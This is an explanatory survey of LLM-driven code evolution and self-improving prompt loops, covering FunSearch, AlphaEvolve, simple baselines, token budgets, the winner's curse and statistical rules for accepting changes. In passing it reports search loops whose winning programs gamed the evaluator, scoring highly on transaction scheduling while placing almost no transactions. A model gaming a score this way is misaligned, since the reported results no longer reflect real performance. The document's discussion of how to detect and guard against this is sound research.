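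### Local optima and what diversity buys

A loop that always builds on the incumbent can get stuck at a local optimum, a version that no small change improves even though much better versions exist. In a standard test problem, the goal is to fit 26 circles of any sizes into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 fit in a five-by-five grid, and a 26th of radius 0.041 fits in one of the gaps, for a total of 2.541. Every circle is wedged in place, so no change to a single circle can raise the total. The best known arrangements reach about 2.636, but a loop that moved one circle at a time would have to accept a lower total before it could reach them.

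An archive can keep a weaker candidate that later leads to a better one. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) started searches for a mobile-network controller from different programs. A 40-line program that scored 0.204 improved to 0.564 on average, while a 134-line program that scored 0.297 reached only 0.394. A loop that kept only the higher-scoring starting program would have discarded the one that led to the better result. The programs also differed in structure and in the knowledge they contained, so length may not be the reason.

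Keeping a diverse set of programs means using some proposals on weaker ones, which leaves fewer for the best. Diversity also matters less when the proposer can make large changes. A language model can replace the whole grid with a different layout in one edit, so it may not get stuck on a version that would trap a loop making small random changes.

### FunSearch, step by step

Google DeepMind's FunSearch showed that such a loop could find new mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three in a line. A person wrote a program that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch changed only the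 function that assigns priorities.

1. The database starts with several islands, each holding a copy of the initial program.
2. To build a prompt, the system picks an island at random and takes two programs from it. It labels the weaker one version 0 and the stronger one version 1, and asks for version 2.
3. A small, fast language model writes the new function.
4. The evaluator runs it and discards it if it fails, exceeds its time or memory limit, or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise the program joins the island its parents came from.
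5. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

Within an island, programs with the same score on every test input form a cluster, so a hundred copies of one idea count as one choice. The system picks cluster *i*, with score *sᵢ*, with probability

*Pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*)

The temperature *T* controls how strongly selection favours high-scoring clusters. A cluster that scores one point higher is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at *T* = 1 and 55 times as likely at *T* = 0.25. The temperature falls as the island fills up and then jumps back up, so the search alternates between exploring widely and concentrating on its best programs. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

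FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Results of this kind took about a million samples in total, and only 4 of 140 runs found this one. At that success rate, it would take about 100 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once, so someone who tried a single run would probably have concluded that the method didn't work.

People also improved the search by reading the programs it produced. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed a symmetry in the best program and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain several times larger than the first.

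### AlphaEvolve, step by step

AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, can change hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch changed 10 to 20. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, and marks the parts the system may change. Each round then has five steps:

1. The program database supplies a parent to improve and several other programs as inspiration. Course notes from the University of Virginia describe the database as a combination of islands and separate niches, like the cells in the prompt-shortening example.
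2. The system writes a prompt with these programs, their scores and instructions for the change. The user can add equations or research papers. Some of the wording varies at random, and a language model can suggest improvements to the instructions, which evolve in a database of their own.
3. One of two models proposes the change. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produces many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones. They usually return only the lines to replace.
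4. The evaluator runs the new program on increasingly difficult tests and stops if the results are poor. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity.
5. The program and its scores go into the database. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes an open system of the same kind, explains that a full database ranks its programs by measures such as score and diversity and deletes some of them.

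A single evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines. The user chooses whether the program constructs a solution directly or searches for one within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits symmetric solutions, which short programs can describe, and that custom search algorithms suit irregular ones.

In AlphaEvolve, the model answers once per round and cannot test its edit before submitting it. NVIDIA's AVO (March 2026) replaces the single answer with a coding agent that can run the code, find what is slowing it down and try again before submitting. The Virginia notes report that in seven days AVO explored more than 500 ideas for speeding up attention, a central operation in language models, and produced 40 accepted versions. The best ran up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading hand-tuned implementation. This shows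 what an agent can achieve as the proposer, but not whether a simpler way of proposing changes could have achieved the same result for the same money.

### AlphaEvolve's results and what has surpassed them

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* announcement (2025) reported a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another program made a key operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It developed the optimisation program that made this possible through 15 successive changes, which would have been hard to reach in a single attempt.

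Across more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved it about 20% of the time. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses outside mathematics. The system helped reduce errors in detecting DNA variants by 30% and cut the extra data written by Spanner, Google's database, by 20%. It had also become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. These improvements are useful, but without a comparison at the same budget they show little about how much the archive contributed. Google Cloud made the system generally available in July 2026, according to a post by its product manager Anant Nawalgaria.

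Other systems have since passed several of the mathematical results. The table uses figures collected by Beck and colleagues.

| Problem | Goal | AlphaEvolve | Later result | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.635863 | 2.635983 | Several systems |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380923 | 0.380876 | TTT-Discover |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.21 | Hyra |

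The leading circle packings now differ by less than 0.00000001, so their ranking is weak evidence of which system searches better. Two mathematicians published improvements on a problem about sums and differences of sets within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Simple searches on the same budget

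Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether such results require an elaborate search. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One draws independent samples and keeps the best. The other, a sequential method, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, regardless of score, and asks for another batch. After a few rounds it can start again from scratch.

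Each method had $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. The sequential method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems, and independent sampling did so on four. All three tied on two problems. The other seven were:

| Problem | Goal | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential method | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
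| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

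Excluding ties, the sequential method won four times and lost three, while independent sampling won twice and lost five times. This is good evidence that the sequential method is competitive, but not that it is better, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. None of the $20 searches came close to AlphaEvolve on the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

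The formulation of the problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 searches improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a larger class of solutions. With another $20, the three searches all reached 0.3482, a gain roughly twenty times as large as the first.

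Expert hints in the prompt can also distort a comparison. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its best result in three out of three runs with its usual prompt, which includes hints such as placing larger circles in the centre, but in one out of three without those hints. The people using AlphaEvolve also did much of the work of guiding its search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

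The simple methods also did well on other kinds of task. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult scheduling and planning problems when each method could generate 50 programs. The sequential method beat AIDE in six of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, while independent sampling beat it in only two. Trying ideas one after another can therefore be worthwhile even without a tree search.

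When the score is noisy, a search may select candidates that were lucky rather than good. Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to design scaffolds, which are simple harnesses that answer competition mathematics questions through a series of model calls. The searches ran each scaffold three times on a small set of questions. On new questions, the winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, compared with about 5 for majority voting, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting also beat every scaffold the searches found.

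Scoring the chosen scaffolds ten times on the original questions showed that their first scores had been too high, and the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared. A two-stage evaluation helped by giving every scaffold a quick test and then retesting the top 20% more thoroughly. This used about half the resources needed to test them all thoroughly. With this evaluation, independent sampling found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

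### Paying for both sides in tokens

Published comparisons often give independent sampling too small a budget because researchers usually match the number of candidate programs rather than the tokens, money or computing time each method uses. Oved and colleagues measured the difference this makes in their study of token costs. They examined 600 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with 40 runs for each combination of five tasks and three evolutionary methods, and 200 rounds per run. For comparison, they also drew 8,000 independent samples per task.

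An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, a proposal used about six times as many tokens because its prompt included the current program and part of the archive. For the same number of tokens, independent sampling should therefore get about six times as many attempts.

The table gives the best evolutionary score divided by the best score from independent samples, with both using the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary methods. The second model was Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the others.

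| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Packing 26 circles | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Copying data between cloud regions | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

Of the 15 pairs tested with GPT-5 mini, only the three on the Heilbronn problem showed an advantage above 5%, with evolution ahead by 23% to 28%. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think editing a good arrangement keeps improving it for a long time, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash show that the benefit also depends on the model.

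Checking the winning programs changed the results more than comparing methods at equal tokens instead of equal proposals. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its winning program placed only 3 of 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues required every transaction to be placed, the factor fell to 1.02. At equal tokens, the average ratio across all 15 pairs was 1.07 with the checks and would have been about 1.35 without them. Switching from equal proposals to equal tokens lowered the checked average only from 1.09 to 1.07.

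A longer comparison would probably show a larger advantage for evolution, because this one stops when the independent samples run out. At that point sampling has nearly stopped improving, while evolution is still improving and has used only about a fifth of its recorded proposals.

A small percentage can also matter a great deal to someone trying to beat a mathematical record, though it may not to someone who needs a reasonable schedule. In circle packing, a ratio of about 1.04 separates the five-by-five grid from the record.

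Tokens are the right measure only when they are the main cost. If each evaluation needs hours of GPU time, taking six times as many samples uses six times as much GPU time, so matching the number of evaluations is fairer. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari gave each method 64 proposals for their network controller. On unseen data, evolution closed 32.1% of the gap between a simple rule and a controller with perfect information about the current signal, compared with 16.3% for independent sampling. Evolution that started from an expert's rule closed 64.9%, but the expert's rule alone closed 58.9%.

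### Hill sampling

In each round of hill sampling, the model writes *N* separate edits of a single incumbent, and the loop scores them all. The best edit replaces the incumbent if its score is at least as high. Accepting ties lets the search move between equally good programs. Beck and colleagues set *N* to 64 or 512. The incumbent keeps its old score, which is safe for exact mathematical results but would preserve a lucky score on a noisy task.

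With batches of 512 edits, the method found its best circle packing after 14 rounds (7,168 edits), which took under five hours on eight H100 GPUs with a 20-billion-parameter open model. It also beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős's minimum overlap problem after 70 rounds. On sums and differences of sets, it did no better than independent edits of the starting program. The starting code for that problem searched only integers below 250, while the best known solutions contain much larger ones. A separate run used a different model, no starting code and a hint about the structure of good solutions, and its score rose from about 96% of AlphaEvolve's to 99%.

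Beck and colleagues then tried to improve hill sampling on the minimum overlap problem. They kept several high-scoring parents, added random or deliberately different ones, put several programs in one prompt and ran separate populations. None of these changes improved the results significantly, and all lowered the average. The test covered only one problem and one model, so archives may still help elsewhere, but the results suggest trying a single incumbent first.

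The Heilbronn results support the same order. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, the sequential method, which keeps no archive of diverse programs, beat independent sampling by 9% on that problem and also beat ShinkaEvolve. Much of evolution's advantage on the problem may therefore come from building on earlier work. Comparing hill sampling directly with an archive on the Heilbronn problem, at equal tokens, would be more informative than another test on circle packing.

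### Many starts or long runs

A budget of 800 proposals allows four runs of 200 rounds or forty runs of 20. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared such splits using 40 recorded runs for each task and method. They calculated the expected best score for each combination of runs and rounds.

The best split between the number of runs and their length varied widely. On the task of scheduling language-model servers, with a budget of about 800 proposals, one method did best with four runs of 196 rounds and another with 36 runs of 22 rounds. But even forty full runs gained these two methods almost nothing on this task, so a poor split would have made little difference to the results.

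The number of runs can also change which method looks best. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the higher expected score with one run, 0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX. With forty runs each, EvoX led by 0.0352 to 0.0350. The difference is small, but the reversal shows why a single run is a poor basis for choosing a method. Forty runs also raised both scores by at least 15%, but used forty times the budget.

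Some of the other examples are less reliable. One method appeared to need only 40 rounds on transaction scheduling, but its best programs skipped nearly all the transactions. The search had found this exploit early and could not raise the score any further. A short run that reaches a high score and then stops improving needs the same check for exploits as any other sudden jump in score.

### Splitting a budget with pilot runs

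Nobody can yet predict the best split of the budget for a new task, but a few short runs can rule out bad ones. The procedure below combines methods from these studies, none of which tested it as a whole. Suppose the budget is 20 million tokens, an independent sample uses 5,000 tokens and an edit of an earlier program uses 25,000.

1. Choose the unit of cost and include failed calls, retries and evaluations. Use the same model, task description and evaluator for every method, and try to improve the formulation before paying for a long search.
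2. Spend 2 million tokens on 400 independent samples. This gives a baseline and shows how often the model produces a valid program.
3. Spend 3 million on six runs of 20 edits, each building on its own incumbent. Record the best score and total tokens after every edit.
4. Check the best programs from both methods for exploits. If scores are noisy, retest the leaders.
5. Compare the methods at the same cost. Four runs of 20 edits cost 2 million tokens, the same as the 400 samples. Six runs stopped after 13 edits cost slightly less.
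6. Spend the remaining 15 million in stages. If sampling did as well as the runs, buy more samples. If the runs were still improving at the end, extend them. If they had levelled off at very different scores, start more.

There are several ways to choose four of the six runs, so step 5 should average over all of them. With *n* pilot scores sorted from worst to best as *M₁* to *Mₙ*, the expected best of *k* runs is

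Σᵢ *Mᵢ* × C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. For example, suppose five runs score 10, 12, 13, 15 and 20. One run has an expected score of 14, and the best of two has an expected score of 16.3. If doubling the length of one run would raise its score by only 1 point, a second start is the better purchase.

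The formula cannot predict scores beyond the pilot's length or number of runs. The remaining 15 million tokens are enough for about 100 more edits in each of the six runs, or for 30 new runs of 20 edits, but the pilot tested neither option. Using a third of them and then recalculating leaves the rest available if the plan needs to change. If several runs have stalled at different kinds of solution by then, an archive is worth testing because it could give the proposer access to all of them.

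## Deciding which changes to keep

A loop needs a rule for whether to accept a candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Autoresearch, like most loops, accepts any improvement in score. That is safe when the evaluator is exact, as in circle packing. When the evaluator is noisy, a candidate may score higher because it is better or because it was lucky. The more candidates a loop compares, the more luck the winner is likely to have had, even if no candidate games the score.

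### The winner's curse

If a model writes four new versions of a prompt, all exactly as good as the old one, a loop might test all five on the same 16 questions and keep the one that scores highest. Ignoring ties, each is equally likely to win, so there is an 80% chance that the loop replaces the old prompt with one that is no better. The winning score also overstates, on average, how well that prompt will do on other questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high even when each score on its own is unbiased.

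Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and *e* the standard deviation of the noise in a measured gain. Then

σ² = *s*² + *e*²

*h*² = *s*² ÷ σ²

expected overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured gains, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is the average maximum of several draws from a standard normal distribution, one per candidate, and is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. On average the winner's measured gain exceeds the average candidate's by σκ, but only a fraction *h*² of this lead is real.

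The noise shrinks as the test set grows. With *n* test items, *e*² = *v* ÷ *n*, where *v* is roughly the share of items that only one of the two versions gets right. In Hu and Tang's runs, *v* ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. In the table, *v* = 0.05, *s* = 2 percentage points and there are four candidates.

| Test items | Noise *e* | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead | Expected overstatement |
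|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 points | 6.1 points | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 64 | 2.8 points | 3.5 points | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 256 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |

The larger set gives a more accurate score and also picks better candidates, since the winner's real lead more than doubles.

The formula treats each candidate's noise as independent, but all the candidates are compared with the same incumbent. If the incumbent scored low on these items by chance, every candidate looks better by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. This shared error averages zero on a fresh test set, so *e* should exclude it. It made up about half of the noise variance in Hu and Tang's runs. Removing half of the variance from the example lowers the overstatement to 3.6 points with 16 items and 0.5 with 256.

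Accepting only candidates that appear to improve adds more bias when most candidates are harmful. With the same noise and 16 items, a candidate that is really 5.6 points worse than the incumbent scores higher about 16% of the time. When it does, the loop records an average gain of about 2.9 points. A log of accepted changes can therefore show steady progress while real accuracy falls.

### Models that rewrote their own instructions

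Hu and Tang tested this in a preregistered study, with the design and hypotheses fixed before the first run. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received four of its mistakes and wrote four rewrites. The simple loop accepted the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instructions on a selection set, which was fixed for the whole run. Each condition had eight runs with different random seeds. They measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items.

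| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 selection items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | The same, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than held-out accuracy with 16 items, but only 1 to 5 points higher with 256. This gap isn't exactly how much the scores overstate the improvement, because the starting instruction can also score too high or too low on a small set. But the overstatement can be just as large. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

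The larger set clearly produced better instructions on TREC. It made no clear difference on GSM8K, and the loop produced almost no improvement on Banking77 at any set size.

Selection was difficult because most rewrites after the first round were not improvements. In separate runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites were improvements. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the instruction they would replace, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger or newer models were little better at proposing rewrites.

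After an adjustment for accepting only apparent gains, the statistical model predicted the average overstatement of gains in the first round well. With 16 items, the overstatement for accepted changes averaged 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. The actual and predicted figures were 3.2 and 3.8 with 64 items, and 0.1 and 1.3 with 256. Predictions for individual tasks were much worse. On Banking77 with 16 items, the actual overstatement was 12.9 points, and the model predicted 7.0.

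In later rounds, the measured gains of changes accepted on 16 items were overstated by 5.2 points, about half of what the model predicts for fresh items. Hu and Tang suggest the overstatement is smaller because of "lock-in", in which an incumbent's lucky score makes it harder to replace. For example, if the incumbent's true accuracy is 60% but it scored 75% on the selection set, a candidate with a true accuracy of 65% will usually score lower and be rejected. Lock-in keeps out many harmful changes and may also keep out some good ones.

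Drawing new test items every round removes lock-in, but the loop did worse in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Over three runs, it accepted 33 changes instead of 16, 39% of them were harmful instead of 25%, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that new items are not enough if the loop still accepts any improvement.

The gap between reported and real gains also appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a better starting point, a competent instruction from one of its earlier runs. With 16 items, the reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6.

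Hu and Tang found the same problem in two existing prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2 (which searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions). The table shows each optimiser's average gain over the starting prompt on its own validation set and on the held-out items.

| Optimiser and task | 16 items: reported gain | 16 items: real gain | 256 items: reported gain | 256 items: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
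| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With the 16-item set, GEPA's measured gain was too high, but its prompts were no worse than with the 256-item set. Both runs used the same number of evaluations, so GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts with 16 items and only 9 with 256. MIPROv2 chose from the same proposals with either set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so these results don't undermine them.

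These experiments changed only instructions, and the largest proposer had 27 billion parameters. None involved code or agents working through long tasks. An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, which adds noise and would make the winner's curse worse. A much stronger proposer, though, might write fewer harmful changes.

### Six rules for accepting a change

The simplest rule is to keep any change that improves the measured score. A stricter rule is to keep a change only if it improves the score by at least a fixed amount, such as twice the noise found by rescoring the current version.

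A paired test runs the current version and the candidate on the same items and counts only the items where their results differ. If the versions are equally good, the candidate has a 50% chance of winning each of these items. The test accepts the candidate if at least as many wins as it got would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. Five wins and no losses are enough, since the probability of winning all five by chance is 3.1%.

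Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. Luck that helped the candidate on the first half is unlikely to carry over to the second.

A Bayesian threshold uses a pilot run, with many test items, to learn what proposed changes are usually worth. If a typical change has an average effect of μ and the noise is independent, the candidate with the best score should replace the incumbent when its measured gain exceeds

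−μ × *e*² ÷ *s*²

Suppose the average change in the earlier example lowers the score by 2 points. The threshold for keeping a change is then 15.6 points with 16 items and 1.0 with 256. Accepting any measured improvement is the best rule only if changes neither raise nor lower the score on average. A paired test at the 5% level does not account for the pilot. Under the normal approximation, its threshold is about 9 points with 16 items and 2.3 with 256.

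*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The loop starts with one unit of imaginary money and, at every item where the two versions disagree, bets half of what it has on the candidate. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the money reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The loop can therefore check the result after every item and stop early. Doing this with an ordinary test would make the test unreliable.

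To compare the rules, Hu and Tang replayed recorded candidates and used each rule to make single decisions on fresh items. The last two columns give the average change in held-out accuracy per decision, in percentage points.

| Rule | Fewest extra wins that can pass, 16 items | Effect of a decision, 16 items | Effect of a decision, 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 1 | −0.47 | +0.50 |
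| Fixed threshold, tuned on a pilot | Depends on the pilot | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| Paired test at 5% | 5 | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Select-then-confirm | 2 | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Bayesian threshold from a pilot | Depends on the pilot | +0.28 | +0.66 |
| PACE | 8 | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Always choosing correctly | – | +1.40 | +1.61 |

With 16 items, every alternative avoided the losses of the simple rule, mainly by accepting fewer changes. The simple rule accepted a change in 44% of decisions and the Bayesian threshold in 8%, but nearly 60% of the changes accepted by either rule were harmful. The Bayesian threshold also depends on a suitable pilot. With a pilot from a different task, the threshold did no better than the ordinary paired test.

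With only 16 items, hardly any change can pass the strict tests. Five extra wins are a measured gain of 31 percentage points, and eight are a gain of 50.

### Why strict rules helped in one study and not in another

Shawn reports large benefits from PACE over whole runs. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, reused 40 test items, and checked each accepted change on 120 separate items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by about 57 points for the 1.5B model and 74 for the 3B model. In every run, PACE accepted that change and no others. The simple rule accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain on the separate items. With the 1.5B model, both rules ended with the same accuracy, but PACE needed 18% fewer evaluations. With the 3B model, the average gain was 74 points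 for PACE and 54 for the simple rule, whose results varied widely between runs.

In another experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the agent's answers varied at random. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run and stayed at the starting level.

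In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, by contrast, none of the stricter rules improved the final result overall. With 16 items, the Bayesian threshold ended an average of 2.1 points below the simple rule and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. The paired test accepted only three changes in 32 runs and missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain on TREC. PACE itself was used only in the replay of single decisions. Earlier exploratory loops used a similar betting test, which accepted nothing with 16 items and ended below the simple rule on TREC with 64.

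The two studies tested the rules on gains of very different sizes. On 40 items, a candidate that is 57 percentage points better wins about 23 more items than it loses and easily passes PACE's test, while one that is 5 points better wins only about two more and almost never passes. When Shawn planted a smaller gain of 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and the simple rule captured all 18.

More items don't always solve this. With half the money at stake on every bet, the money tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but PACE will probably reject it no matter how many items are tested. Smaller bets would fix this but would slow down decisions on large gains.

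The noise also differed between the studies. In Hu and Tang's loops, each version kept its score, so a version that had scored well by luck was hard to beat, and the simple rule accepted only about two changes per run with 16 items. In Shawn's second experiment, the agent sampled its answers, so a change was more likely to look like an improvement by chance. The studies' results agree where there was little to gain. On Banking77 with 16 items, the paired test accepted no changes and lost nothing, while the simple rule accepted 12 changes over eight runs and ended slightly below where it started.

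*TAME*, by Hamm and Zhang (2026), supports this explanation. Their prompt-editing loop started from a strong prompt, which left little room for improvement, and drew new test items for every decision. Without a threshold, 54 of 120 accepted changes brought no gain, and accuracy dropped by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs. Requiring a gain of at least one standard error prevented such drops in all 10 runs and reduced the final gain only from 3.7 points to 3.4. Requiring two standard errors reduced it to 1.3. A modest threshold is therefore useful when the loop redraws its test items, but on a fixed set, an incumbent's lucky score may already act as a threshold.

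### Limiting errors over a whole run

PACE limits the chance of error for one candidate at a time. If a loop tests 100 useless candidates, it may still accept up to five on average. Choosing the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the items in later rounds, weakens even that guarantee.

Some methods divide a single error budget among all the tests in a run. *SGM* (2025) confirms each proposed change with a statistical test that draws on this budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each new change a smaller share, so the total stays within the budget however many tests are run. As a result, later changes need stronger evidence, just when the remaining improvements are likely to be small.

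*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes this by limiting the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, instead of the chance of accepting any harmful change. Its method, TRUST, can then accept changes on weaker evidence as the number of accepted changes grows. Suppose a run has 20 rounds and a limit of 10%, split equally between rounds. In a betting test like PACE's, the bets on a candidate must turn a stake of 1 into 200 if the loop has accepted nothing yet, but only into 40 after four acceptances. TRUST also lets a language model assign more of the limit to promising candidates, and it tolerates losses below a chosen size.

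On question answering and programming tasks with two 2026 models, TRUST lowered the share of accepted changes that made things worse from 45.59% under the simple rule to 2.78%. It also had the highest average final gain of the rules tested, 24.84 points. This is the best evidence so far that a stricter rule doesn't have to slow a loop down, and it limits Hu and Tang's negative result to the rules they tried. TRUST's guarantee depends on a correction for the bias from reusing test items. The user has to choose the size of that correction, and the guarantee fails if the true bias is larger.

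All these rules use an average, which can rise while one kind of task gets much worse. Hamm and Zhang had Qwen3-4B edit one prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems. In one run, the first accepted change raised average accuracy from 39% to 61% but lowered geometry accuracy from 29% to 8%. Under rules that checked only the average, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs. Later changes reversed the damage in all 13, so a test of the final prompt would not have revealed the drop. In a product that deploys each accepted version immediately, users would have encountered the failures before they were fixed.

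Rejecting any candidate that makes a category much worse than it is under the incumbent still lets small losses add up. If each change may lower a category by 5 points, ten changes may lower it by 50. Hamm and Zhang instead compare every category with its level at the start of the run, or with the best level it has reached. Under these rules, no category fell by more than 20 points in any of 30 runs. The final gain was about 6 points smaller with the starting level as the reference and 10 points smaller with the best level.

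### Using the same test items again and again

Reusing the same test items makes the winner's curse harder to correct, because later candidates depend on earlier scores. A proposer that sees which changes scored well learns something about the test items as well as the task. Kim and Park's loop tried about 5,000 configurations of a video-safety classifier on the same 592 videos, and errors fell from 28 to 12. The last recorded improvement missed one fewer unsafe video but raised two more false alarms. After so many comparisons, a difference that small could easily be luck.

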